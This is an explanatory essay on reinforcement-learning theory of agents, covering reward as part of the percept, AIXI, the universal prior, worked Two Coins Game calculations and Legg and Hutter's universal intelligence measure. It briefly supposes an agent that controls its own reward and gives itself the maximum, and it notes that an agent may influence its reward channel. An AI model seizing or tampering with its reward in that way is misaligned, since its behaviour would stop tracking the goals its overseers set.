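# Reward as part of what an agent perceives, and the environment as the definer of its goal

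## Agents, percepts and three ways to give an agent a goal

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in signals and chooses actions in response, such as a chess program, a robot arm, a rat in a maze or a person at a keyboard. Its environment is whatever is outside the agent, and it receives the agent's actions and sends signals back. Much of the theory of agents describes only the signals and actions that pass between the two, not how either works inside.

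Such a description still needs a goal, because without one we can't tell whether the agent is doing well. In one family of models, the agent receives a number, the reward, as part of what it perceives, rather than a stated goal. Its task is to collect as much reward as possible. Because the environment produces the agent's perceptions, including the reward, it also determines what counts as success.

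The idea of giving an agent its goal through a reward signal comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto explain it in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their standard textbook, first published in 1998. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Marcus Hutter used it to define an ideal agent that can be specified exactly in mathematics but that no computer can run. He called the agent AIξ there, and his *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) uses the now-standard spelling, AIXI. Shane Legg and Hutter later wanted a definition of intelligence that would fit any machine, so they had to argue for the reward signal, which others had mostly assumed. They give the argument in about a page in *A Formal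 Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006) and repeat it nearly word for word, with much more surrounding material, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They don't claim that the framework is new, and they point out that control engineers use the same one under other names.

### The loop

An agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends a percept, the agent replies with an action, and the cycle repeats. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) uses "percept" for what Legg and Hutter call a perception. A percept consists of a reward and an observation, which is everything in the percept except the reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the possible percepts are (cold, 0.0), (warm, 1.0) and (hot, 0.3), where the word is the observation and the number is the reward. Rewards in their model always lie between 0 and 1.

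Write a for an action, o for an observation and r for a reward, and number them in order. The interaction then leaves a record, the history:

o₁ r₁ a₁ o₂ r₂ a₂ o₃ r₃ a₃ …

(In Hutter's version of 2000 the agent moves first. Nothing hangs on this.)

A policy, written π, is the rule the agent uses to pick its next action given the history so far. π(a₃ | o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂) is the probability that the agent takes action a₃ after the history o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂, and a deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action. Legg and Hutter identify the agent with its policy and put no limits on what produces it. Their examples include an algorithm printing the digits of √e and a human pushing buttons.

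The environment, μ, has the same form with the roles exchanged. It is a probability distribution over the next percept, given everything that has happened:

μ(oₖrₖ | o₁r₁a₁ … oₖ₋₁rₖ₋₁aₖ₋₁)

This distribution generates the observation and reward together. The rule that assigns rewards is part of μ rather than a separate component of the formalism.

In the textbook version, presented in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the agent receives a state, and a policy maps states to actions. A state describes the situation so completely that knowing the earlier past would not improve any prediction. Legg and Hutter use whole histories instead. Their definition covers, without modification, an environment that rewards the agent for repeating a word displayed forty steps earlier, whereas in the textbook setting somebody must first build the memory of that word into the state.

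In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto count everything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment, including a robot's own motors and sensors. They also place the computation of reward there, because it defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. The reward therefore counts as external even when something inside the body produces it, as when an animal turns food into satisfaction.

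Hutter has a more political reason for having the environment give the reward, which he calls "credit". Without credit, his agent and environment are two machines exchanging symbols, and their roles are interchangeable. He introduces credit to break this symmetry. He writes that humans will eventually be the environment with which the system communicates, and that they want to dictate what is good and what is wrong, "not the other way round". He adds that the system can still become more intelligent than its environment, and that the environment can learn too, although only the system is forced to.

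Legg and Hutter concede that this arrangement is a simplification, because a reward is an interpretation of the state of the world and the universe itself contains no rewards for particular agents. They say the most accurate model would have three parts: an agent, an environment, and a separate goal system that inspects the environment and issues rewards. They include the goal system in the environment because two parts are enough for their purpose.

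### Built in, explained or signalled

Legg and Hutter set out to make precise an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent with no goal might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but nobody could observe that intelligence, and it would make no practical difference. So the agent needs a goal, and Legg and Hutter ask how it can know what that goal is.

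The designer could build the goal into the agent, but they say this limits each agent to one goal. Replacing the goal later doesn't generally remove the limit, because an agent in their formalism is its policy, and a machine with a new goal usually follows a new policy, which makes it a different agent. A tester who changed the goal between trials would get one result from each of many agents, when the aim was to learn how well a single agent copes with many goals.

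Another way to give an agent a goal is to explain it, which works for people but requires an agent that understands language. In 2006 Legg and Hutter wrote that direct explanation "will obviously not work" even on a dog or a cat; a year later they softened this to "not very effective". Their premise looks dated now that chatbots follow instructions in plain English, but I doubt this weakens the argument. In the 2007 paper, the measure was meant to cover humans, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots on one scale, so it needed a way of setting goals that works for all of them.

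The third way to give an agent a goal is through a reward channel. Legg and Hutter add a line of communication "with the simplest possible semantics", which signals how good the agent's present situation is. They call this a blend of the other two methods. The aim of maximising the signal is fixed, like a built-in goal, while the particular task comes from outside the agent, as it does with an explanation. The agent needs no vocabulary, and nobody has to rebuild it between tasks.

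The reward channel presupposes that the agent pursues reward. A machine that could solve every puzzle but did not pursue reward would appear unintelligent in this framework. This is a restriction on a measure of intelligence, though a milder one than requiring every agent to read English.

Legg and Hutter distinguish two senses of "goal". In the narrow sense, the agent's goal is always to get reward. In the broad sense, its goal is whatever earns reward in its environment, so it can vary as much as environments do. In the example with three temperature percepts, a good agent will learn to keep the place warm if the reward of 1.0 is attached to "warm". If the 1.0 is attached to "cold" instead, the same agent, with its code unchanged, has the opposite task.

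Legg and Hutter compare this arrangement to animal training. A dog may have the same narrow goal from day to day, to get more treats, but the trainer decides what it has to do for one, such as a trick on Monday and a puzzle on Tuesday. Psychologists who test animals have to rely on this method because they cannot tell a rat what the experiment is about. The drawback, which Legg and Hutter also report, is that a low score alone does not show whether the animal failed to solve the task or never found out what the task was.

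### Counting reward over time

"As much reward as possible" is still ambiguous, because rewards arrive at different times. Legg and Hutter compare two agents. One quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle. The other explores for 80 cycles, earning an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the quick agent has about 90 and the explorer 36. The explorer catches up at cycle 640, and after 1,000 cycles it leads by 936 to 900. Which agent is better depends on how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones.

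An agent clearly should not maximise only its next reward. Hutter describes a chess-playing agent that receives a reward of 1 at the end of each game it wins and nothing in between. On almost every move, the next reward is zero whatever the agent does, so maximising it would give the agent no reason to prefer one move to another.

The standard remedy is geometric discounting. Choose a rate γ between 0 and 1 and multiply a reward that lies i steps ahead by γ to the power i. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 that is ten steps away counts as

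0.7 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.42

and the same reward a hundred steps away counts as just over 0.004. (Sutton and Barto start the count one step later, so that in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* the first figure would come to 0.44.) A common rule of thumb puts the effective horizon, the distance beyond which rewards hardly matter, at 1/(1 − γ), which here is 20 steps.

The value of a policy in an environment is then the discounted total that one should expect when the two interact:

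V(π, μ) = E(γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …) / Γ

E is the average over all the histories that π and μ can produce together, weighted by probability. Γ is the sum γ + γ² + γ³ + …, and dividing by it keeps the result between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95, the quick agent has a value of about 0.9 and the explorer about 0.21. At γ = 0.999, the explorer has the higher value, 0.94 compared with 0.9. The ranking flips at γ ≈ 0.998, and the formula gives no reason to choose one value of γ over another.

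This bothered Legg and Hutter, who wanted a single definition of intelligence and not a family of them indexed by γ. Any fixed horizon is also too short for some task: five steps of foresight suffice for tic-tac-toe and fall short in chess. They considered weights of 1/i², under which an agent looks further ahead the older it gets, and then settled on something simpler. They admit only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. No discounting is needed after that, and value is just the expected sum:

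V(π, μ) = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1

The preference for early or late reward is now part of the environment, which may give most of its total reward in the first few cycles or delay it for thousands.

### Program length and the universal prior

These definitions measure how well a policy does in a given environment μ. The agent does not know μ, and no finite history will single it out. Legg and Hutter illustrate the difficulty with a common question from intelligence tests, which asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8. The rule 2k gives 10. The rule 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers but gives 58. People usually answer 10, in line with Occam's razor, which favours the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data.

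Using the razor in mathematics requires a measure of simplicity. Hutter adopted one that goes back to work by Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin in the 1960s. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it on some fixed universal computer. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A long string of coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because there are far fewer short programs than strings of that length.

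The same measure applies to any environment whose probabilities a program can compute, including those that involve chance. For example, a very short program can compute the rule "heads with probability one half", even though no program computes a typical run of coin tosses. K(μ) is, in effect, the length of the shortest program that describes μ.

The universal prior gives each computable environment μ the weight 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the length in bits of its shortest program. Each additional bit halves the weight, so an environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's gets 1/1024 of the weight. These are the weights before any evidence comes in. As percepts arrive, the agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule, multiplying each one by the probability its environment gave to the observed percept and then rescaling. Environments that predicted badly lose weight, and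 any that gave the observed percept zero probability are eliminated.

How simple an environment is, in this sense, does not determine how easy it is. Legg and Hutter describe an environment with complex relations between actions and observations that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Its program is long, so its weight is tiny, yet an agent that does nothing succeeds in it perfectly.

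The prior has two technical limits. First, program length depends on the computer chosen as the reference. Changing the computer alters K by at most a constant, the length of a program that lets one machine simulate the other. But a constant number of bits in K is a constant factor in the weights, so a 100-bit translator can change the weights by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰. Second, K is not computable, so any working system needs a simpler substitute. Veness and colleagues, who built the first practical approximation of AIXI, replaced the space of all programs with prediction trees of limited depth and weighted each tree by the length of its code. This kept the preference for short descriptions and made the sum over all the trees fast enough to compute at every step.

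## How the environment carries the goal and the agent finds it out

### Two coins and three ways of paying

Legg and Hutter illustrate their framework with the Two Coins Game. In each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before the coins settle the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 will show heads. The player keeps both coins if the guess is right and gets nothing otherwise. The player is the agent, and the guess is its action. The observation is the number of heads, and the reward is 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. The coins, the tossing and the payout belong to the environment.

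Two fair coins show no heads with probability 1/4, one head with probability 1/2 and two heads with probability 1/4. The guess doesn't affect the coins, but it does affect the payment, so each guess produces its own distribution over percepts. In this table a percept appears as (heads, reward):

| Guess | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (2, 1) | Expected reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
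| 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The six probabilities in each row add up to 1, as they must. The formula that Legg and Hutter print mistakenly assigns the total probability of losing to each losing outcome. After a guess of 0, (1, 0) and (2, 0) each get 3/4, so the row adds up to 1.75. The row for a guess of 1 adds up to 1.5. Their winning probabilities are right, and comparing the guesses requires only those. Guessing 1 earns 50 cents a round on average, and each of the other guesses earns 25. Since no guess affects later coin tosses, the best policy with fair coins is to guess 1 every time.

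If the coins are unfair, the best guess can change. When each coin lands heads with probability p, guessing 1 is best as long as p is between 1/3 and 2/3. If p is 80 per cent, guessing 1 wins 32 per cent of rounds and guessing 2 wins 64 per cent. A good player would therefore keep count of the heads and switch if the coins seemed biased enough.

The table mixes a fact about the coins with a fact about the payments. Probability theory lets us pull them apart:

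μ(o, r | history, a) = μ(o | history, a) × μ(r | history, a, o)

The first factor gives the dynamics, here how the coins fall. The second is the reward rule, which in this game takes only the values 0 and 1 because the guess and the number of heads together determine the payment.

If the coins stay the same and only the second factor changes, so that a player wins the dollar by guessing wrong, a guess of 0 or 2 earns 75 cents on average and a guess of 1 still earns 50. The guess that was best is now the worst. The coins behave the same way in both games, but the formalism treats the games as two environments, and a policy has a separate value in each. In this sense, a tester who defines the environment also defines the task.

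Different reward rules can also share a best policy, so watching a successful player is not always enough to tell what the game rewards. Suppose a new game pays a dollar for every guess of 1, whatever the coins show. With fair coins, always guessing 1 is the best policy in both this game and the original. With the coins that land heads 80 per cent of the time, the best guess is 2 in the original game but still 1 in the new one.

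In the Two Coins Game the player sees everything that determines the reward, but the framework doesn't require this. Another of Legg and Hutter's environments always sends a blank observation and rewards the agent whenever its action differs from its previous one, so the reward is the only informative part of the percept. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, uses the same construction. It defines an environment as dynamics combined with a reward function, which assigns a number to each combination of a change in the environment's state and the agent's action. The agent may see only part of that state, and the report describes the agent's reward as partial information about the task.

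### Payment schedules

The Two Coins Game pays an average of 50 cents a round forever, so it breaks the rule that total reward may never exceed 1. Legg and Hutter call environments that obey this rule reward-summable. To make the game reward-summable, its designer has to shrink the payments or eventually stop them. For example, a correct guess could pay 1/2ᵏ dollars in round k, or a thousandth of a dollar in each of the first 1,000 rounds and nothing after that.

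Learning quickly matters far more when the payments halve each round than when they are equal. With the coins that land heads 80 per cent of the time, a player might guess 1 for ten rounds, notice the bias and guess 2 from then on. With equal payments, this player's expected total is 0.637, close to the best possible 0.64. With halving payments, it is 0.3203, barely more than the 0.32 expected from always guessing 1, because the first ten rounds carry 99.9 per cent of the money.

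Even when total reward is capped, some environments favour giving up immediate reward for a larger one later. Legg and Hutter describe a playground slide on which an agent that rests at the bottom in cycle k earns 1/2ᵏ⁺⁴. Climbing earns nothing, but sliding down in the next cycle earns 16 times what resting would earn in that cycle. Climbing and then sliding therefore earns more than five times as much as resting for both cycles.

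The drawback of the cap, as Legg and Hutter acknowledge, is that it places an additional condition on environments. It excludes any environment that would give a fixed reward for good work indefinitely, which is the obvious way to describe an ongoing job such as keeping a room warm. It also fits poorly with their assumption that there are only finitely many possible percepts. Under that assumption there is a smallest positive reward, which can occur only a limited number of times before the total passes 1, so all reward must eventually stop. Their own examples with halving rewards avoid this only by using infinitely many reward values.

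Critics also objected that an agent's rewards in the universe need not be bounded. Legg and Hutter reply that the bound is a constraint on whatever issues the rewards, and that it is easy to implement, for instance by applying geometric or harmonic discounting. This answers the objection, but whoever writes the environment must still choose how quickly to discount the rewards, even though the measure no longer has a discount rate as a parameter.

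Genewein and colleagues discuss this more openly in the 2026 report. They write that no single way of trading early reward against late reward is optimal for tasks without a fixed end, and they list a time horizon or a discounting scheme among the things one must specify to define AIXI.

### AIXI's rule for choosing an action

The coin player's calculation was easy because the table was known. AIXI has to act without knowing μ. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, puts its rule for choosing the action in cycle k into one line:

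aₖ := arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The brackets after each max and Σ show what it ranges over. The line is easiest to read from the right:

- q is a program, and each program is one hypothesis about the environment. Its length in bits is ℓ(q), and 2^(−ℓ(q)) is its weight, as in the universal prior.
- U is a universal computer, the choice of which affects the weights. It takes q and a list of actions and prints a list of percepts.
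- The condition U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ lets a program into the last sum only if it prints one particular list of percepts. That list consists of everything the agent has received so far, followed by one imagined future.
- [rₖ + … + rₘ] is the total reward in that imagined future. The agent's last cycle is m. Because its lifetime is finite, this version of AIXI needs no discounting.
- Each Σ(or) averages over the percepts that might arrive in a cycle, and each max picks the best action in a cycle. They alternate in order of time because the agent will choose each later action after seeing the percepts that come before it. Chess programs alternate in a similar way between their own best move and the opponent's.
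- arg max returns the action that has the highest expected total, which is the one AIXI takes.

The programs are deterministic, but they can represent coin tosses by containing a list of the results. There are 2ⁿ possible lists for n tosses, and including one makes a program about n bits longer, so each such program has about 1/2ⁿ of the weight it would have without the list. Together they have roughly the same weight as a single program for a fair coin would. After each toss, the programs whose lists don't match the result drop out of the sum. Hutter says that AIXI learns by eliminating programs that are inconsistent with the history, and that noisy environments need no separate treatment because they are mixtures of deterministic ones.

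The reward appears in two places in the formula. Inside the last sum it is evidence, like the observation, because a program must print both correctly to remain in the sum. In the square brackets it is the quantity to maximise. No other term expresses a goal, so a designer who wants AIXI to guess coins correctly can specify that only through the environment.

### Learning the rule and the coins together

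A small Bayesian calculation shows how an agent can find out what it is supposed to do. Suppose the player knows that the coins are fair but doesn't know whether the game rewards correct guesses or every guess of 1. The player considers the two rules equally likely.

In the first round the player guesses 1, one head comes up, and the reward is 1. Under the first rule, this percept has a probability of 1/2, because one head comes up half the time and a guess of 1 is then always rewarded. Its probability is also 1/2 under the second rule. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies both starting probabilities by the same number, so after rescaling the player is exactly as uncertain as before.

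In the second round the player guesses 1 again, but no heads come up and the reward is 0. The first rule gives this percept a probability of 1/4. Under the second rule a guess of 1 always earns a dollar, so a reward of 0 has probability zero. This percept therefore rules out the second rule, and all the probability goes to the first.

Now suppose the player doesn't know the coins either. They may be fair, or they may land heads 80 per cent of the time. Combined with the two reward rules, this makes four hypotheses. The table starts them off as equally likely and shows what a single percept does to them, when the player guesses 1 and gets no heads and no reward:

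| Coins | The game pays for | Probability before | Probability of the percept | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| fair | a correct guess | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| 80% heads | a correct guess | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| fair | a guess of 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% heads | a guess of 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The player learned the reward rule in the same update that moved it a long way towards believing the coins are fair, with no separate step for learning the goal.

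In this case the number of heads was evidence about the coins and the reward was evidence about the rule, but either can be evidence about both. If the coins are covered so that the player sees only the payment, a reward of 0 after a guess of 1 still refutes the second rule. It also slightly favours the biased coins, by 0.58 to 0.42, because a guess of 1 loses more often with them. Seeing the coins can be just as important for learning the reward rule. If the coins are fair and hidden, a player who keeps guessing 1 can never tell a game that pays for correct guesses from one that pays for wrong guesses, since each pays half the time. Seeing the coins once after a payment would show the player which game it is.

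AIXI does the same with infinitely many hypotheses. As Genewein and colleagues describe it, the agent knows neither the dynamics nor the reward function, so its hypotheses cover every computable version of both. A rule that rewards every guess of 1 doesn't depend on the coins, so its program might be three bits shorter than the one that rewards correct guesses. It would then start with eight times the weight, but the second round would still eliminate it.

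Evidence can't eliminate every rival. A game that pays for correct guesses up to round 1,000 and for wrong guesses afterwards fits the first 1,000 rounds exactly as well as the original game. Its only disadvantage over those rounds is a longer program. The agent's view of its goal is therefore a conjecture of the same kind as the answer 10 after 2, 4, 6, 8. (Some of the surviving hypotheses concern the reward channel itself and not the coins, which starts to matter when an agent can influence the channel.)

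### Exploration, fatal mistakes and rare rewards

The player in these examples learned the rule while making the guess with the highest expected reward anyway. Often an agent has to give up some reward to find out more. Suppose the coins are fair again and a player is 80 per cent sure that the game rewards only correct guesses. The player assigns the remaining 20 per cent to a more generous rule, which rewards correct guesses and every guess of 2, right or wrong. Only a guess of 2 can distinguish these rules, and it does so unless both coins land heads.

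In the last round of the game, a guess of 2 earns 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.40 dollars on average, less than the 0.50 from a guess of 1, so testing the generous rule is not worthwhile. A test in an earlier round has a 15 per cent chance of revealing the generous rule, after which the player earns a dollar in every round. This raises the average for each later round to 0.575. With two rounds left, testing earns 0.40 + 0.575 = 0.975, slightly less than the 1.00 from guessing 1 twice. With three rounds left, testing is worthwhile because it earns 0.40 + 2 × 0.575 = 1.55, compared with 1.50 for guessing 1 throughout.

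AIXI's formula contains this calculation, because each later max comes after the percepts that the earlier action produced. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI therefore needs no bonus for trying new things. It explores when it expects the information to lead to more reward, and it stops once it is sufficiently certain about the environment.

The agent can stop exploring too early, however. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) cites a 2011 theorem by Lattimore and Hutter that applies to deterministic policies, including AIXI. For any margin smaller than 1/4, no such policy can guarantee that it will eventually stay within that margin of the best achievable value in every environment of the class.

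AIQI, the agent that Kim and Lee propose, takes a random action with a small fixed probability and otherwise takes the action it currently rates highest. A percept in their formalism is still an observation paired with a reward between 0 and 1. AIQI predicts its own return, which is the discounted sum of its next H rewards, rounded down to one of a fixed number of levels. It does not predict observations or form hypotheses about the environment.

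The return on an action is known only after all H rewards have arrived. AIQI therefore enters past returns into its record of the history only at intervals of at least H steps, and keeps several such records with staggered starting points so that one is ready at every step. A Bayesian mixture of return-predictors uses that record to estimate the return for each available action. AIQI doesn't simulate the environment or plan ahead.

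In the Two Coins Game with H = 1, AIQI would learn how often each guess is rewarded and settle on 1, apart from its random guesses, without having to discover that the reward depends on the coins. Suppose a second game ignores the coins and gives the reward at random, with probability 1/4 for guesses of 0 and 2 and probability 1/2 for a guess of 1. AIQI's predictions would be the same in both games. AIXI could tell them apart the first time it guessed 1, saw one head and received no reward. An agent can evidently learn to do what the environment rewards without representing the rule that determines the reward.

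Kim and Lee prove that AIQI's shortfall eventually stays within any chosen margin if its parameters suit that margin and it meets a condition called a grain of truth. This condition requires the class of predictors AIQI starts from to include the correct one, which is difficult because the returns depend on AIQI's own policy, and that policy depends on the predictors. Kim and Lee meet the condition with a reflective oracle, a theoretical device from earlier work on agents that reason about themselves. They say that every universal agent established before AIQI used an explicit model of its environment.

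The guarantee compares AIQI with the best that is still possible from wherever it has ended up. If a mistake has left it with no chance of future reward, the best possible value has fallen too, and the shortfall is zero. An agent can learn by trial and error only if it survives its errors, and no method of learning removes this limit. Hutter made the point in 2003 with a pair of environments he called HeavenHell, in which the first action, 0 or 1, determines all later rewards. In one environment, action 1 leads to a reward of 1 in every cycle forever and action 0 leads to a reward of 0 forever. In the other, the effects are swapped. Nothing in advance indicates which environment the agent is in. An agent that knew could collect the maximum, but every policy that doesn't know risks getting nothing in at least one of them.

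Legg and Hutter give a grimmer version. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to them one at a time and asks "Yes or No?" The player gets the note for each "Yes" and loses it for each "No". By the thirteenth note a sensible player will have settled on "Yes", but in that round the questioner shoots anyone who says it. They argue that "Yes" was still the intelligent answer, given what the player knew, and that someone not bright enough to spot the pattern might survive by luck. In 2003 Hutter had considered counting an agent's wrong decisions instead of its lost rewards, so that a wrong turn into hell would count as one mistake. That is a fairer way to judge the agent, but it doesn't help anyone who has to release one into an environment with fatal options.

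Rewards must also vary in ways the agent can discover. If the reward is the same whatever the agent does, the agent can learn nothing about the goal. If rewards are very rare, it learns almost as little. Hutter shows this with an example called OnlyOne, which works like a combination lock. A single action earns 1 and every other action earns 0. Each failure rules out only the combination just tried, so with N combinations any method can fail N − 1 times before it succeeds. For a 20-bit combination, that is more than a million failures, even though specifying the environment completely takes only about 20 bits beyond a fixed description of the lock. An environment with a short program can therefore still take a long time to learn.

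If a display showed the combination, the agent would need far fewer rewards than it would to find the combination by search. It would still need some to find out that the display is worth following. Hutter notes that if the early percepts contain enough information about the environment, in any form, the agent can make few errors afterward. So observations can provide most of the details of a goal, even in a framework that defines success by reward alone.

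In 2012 Hutter imagined a humanoid robot with AIXI as its brain. The robot would begin with essentially no knowledge of the world, and he writes that without a teacher at the start it would run out of battery. He thinks even a crude teacher would be enough, as long as the rewards tend to favor the right behavior.

### Which side of the line the reward comes from

Hutter suggests that the robot's reward should combine praise or punishment from its teachers with its own "well-being", such as its battery level and the condition of its parts. Following Sutton and Barto's textbook convention, the formalism treats the battery as part of the environment even though it is inside the robot.

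Legg and Hutter consider making reward part of the agent instead, since the pain a person feels on touching something hot arises inside the person. They reject this because an agent in complete control of its reward could give itself the maximum all the time, which would make the framework meaningless. They suggest that the nearest human equivalent might be taking drugs. Their argument shows that the policy must not be able to set the reward as it likes, but not that the machinery of reward must be in another body, or even in another part of the brain.

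In research on animal motivation, Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, observe that under the standard theory a model's designer decides what counts as rewarding. They instead derive reward from the body's needs. Each of the body's internal variables, such as temperature or water, has a best level. An animal's drive is the distance between its present state and the best one, and the reward for an event is how much the event reduces that drive.

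In the simplest version, with a single variable, the drive is the gap between the current level and the best level. Suppose the best water level is 10 and an animal is at 6. A drink worth 3 units reduces the gap from 4 to 1, for a reward of 3. If the animal is already at 10, the same drink opens a gap of 3, and the reward is −3. (These rewards would need rescaling to fit Legg and Hutter's range of 0 to 1.) The water hole is the same on both visits, so the reward rule has to depend on the state of the animal's body.

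In the Two Coins Game's terms, the animal's water level belongs to the environment, as the water hole does. The policy can influence the level only by finding something to drink, and it can't change the best level or the formula for reward. An animal that couldn't sense its own thirst would find that drinking sometimes raised its reward and sometimes lowered it, and it would have to infer the hidden level from when it last drank. Yoshida and colleagues recommend their approach for robots because the reward system no longer has to be outside the agent's body. By "agent" they mean the whole organism, while the textbook means only the part that chooses, so their claim is compatible with the textbook convention. They also warn against taking "internal" and "external" too strictly, since the boundary is often hard to define.

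Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) argue in *Open Ended Intelligence* that environments do not give rewards, and that some states are merely more favourable than others, relative to an agent's goals and current internal state. Anyone who uses Legg and Hutter's definition must therefore presuppose an agent that already has a clear goal, and with it a rule that assigns values to states.

This objection seems right as a description of nature, and Legg and Hutter had already conceded that the universe contains no rewards for particular agents. It is a weaker objection to the formalism, because the rule that assigns values to states has to be somewhere, and placing it in the environment changes neither the percepts that reach the policy nor the probabilities in the table for the coin game. The thirsty animal can be described either way: water is favourable relative to its needs, or an environment that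 includes its body rewards it for drinking.

The framework allows environments that contain other intelligent agents, provided those agents are computable. A computable opponent is one more program among AIXI's hypotheses, and Genewein and colleagues expressly include environments with biological intelligences, which they assume are computable. Weinbaum and Veitas therefore go too far when they also complain that the framework excludes such environments, on the grounds that nobody can infer other agents' responses without some knowledge of their goals. But AIXI itself is not computable, so it cannot model itself as part of the world or model a second AIXI. Genewein and colleagues list this among the theory's shortcomings, and they report that Meulemans and colleagues addressed it in 2025 with a version in which agents reason about environments that contain other universal agents.

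Weinbaum and Veitas's more serious complaint is that Legg and Hutter's framework doesn't explain where goals come from. They argue that general intelligence begins before problem-solving, with the formation of problems and the gradual process by which an agent becomes distinct from its surroundings. The framework covers neither, because it starts with an agent, an environment and a reward rule already in place, and the agent has to discover the rule. Even the animal at the water hole starts with a best water level it did not choose.

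## Scoring agents by the environments they succeed in

Legg and Hutter include the reward in the environment, and conclude that a tester only has to define the environment completely to test an agent in any particular way. A tester can give the same agent a chess tournament, a maze and the Two Coins Game without examining its internals or explaining the rules to it. If the environment is a computer program, the tester runs the program and scores the agent by the reward it collects.

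A single environment can test one skill, but it can't measure intelligence in general. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, proves this for deterministic agents and environments. If we record a clever agent's actions in an environment, a second agent that repeats them regardless of its percepts earns exactly the same total reward. If that total were the measure of intelligence, every agent would be as intelligent as some agent that ignores its percepts.

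The recording is useless in most other environments. That is a good reason to judge agents by their success in a wide range of environments, as in Legg and Hutter's informal definition.

### The universal intelligence measure

Legg and Hutter want the range of environments to be as wide as possible, but some conceivable environments have no finite description, so no computer could run them as tests. They therefore admit every environment whose probabilities a program can compute, provided its rewards never total more than 1 (making it "reward-summable"). They add that no law of standard physics is known to be uncomputable, so requiring computability probably doesn't exclude the real world.

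The measure covers infinitely many environments, which can't all have the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter use the universal prior, under which each extra bit in the shortest program that computes an environment halves its weight. They regard Occam's razor as part of intelligence and want a measure that on average rewards agents for using it correctly. They also use the unequal weights to answer critics who invoke the No Free Lunch theorem, under which, roughly, no method beats any other on average if every possible problem counts equally.

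The score of an agent π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all the admitted environments μ. Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, stands for the universal intelligence measure. V(π, μ) is the value of π in μ, a number between 0 and 1, and 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of μ. The computer on which K measures program length is usually called the reference machine. The formula has no separate term for the goal.

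A calculation with only two environments shows how the sum behaves. The first is the Two Coins Game with fair coins, which pays a thousandth of a dollar for each right guess over 1,000 rounds, so an agent's value is the share of rounds it wins. The second uses the same coins but pays for wrong guesses. We assume that the program for one environment is one bit shorter than the program for the other, and give the shorter one a weight of 1 and the longer one a weight of 1/2. (The true weights would be much smaller, but only their ratio matters here.) Which program is shorter depends on the reference machine, so the table shows both cases. It ignores the few rounds the learning agent needs to find out which game it is playing.

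| Agent | Value when right guesses pay | Value when wrong guesses pay | Score if the right-guess program is shorter | Score if the wrong-guess program is shorter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always guesses 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Always guesses 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.875 |
| Learns which guesses pay | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 1.000 |

The learner comes first on either machine, because it adapts to the goal it finds. The two agents that never learn change places.

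K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes both the environment's dynamics and its rewards. It roughly equals the length of a program for the dynamics plus the extra bits needed to state the reward rule once the dynamics are known. With the same dynamics, a reward rule that takes 30 bits more than another gets about a billionth of the weight. Goals are therefore weighted without anyone having to judge whether keeping a room warm matters more than winning at chess. But many goals people care about hardly affect the score, because their reward rules take so many bits to state. For example, an environment that rewards an agent for writing a good novel needs a program that recognises good novels, which is bound to be very long.

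An environment can take a long program to describe and still be easy. Legg and Hutter's example is an intricate environment that always gives the maximum reward. They call a problem difficult if its simplest good solution is complex. They weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty because Occam's razor concerns how simple a hypothesis about the world is, not how simple it is to succeed there. An environment that gives every agent the same reward adds the same amount to every agent's score, so it can't change the ranking.

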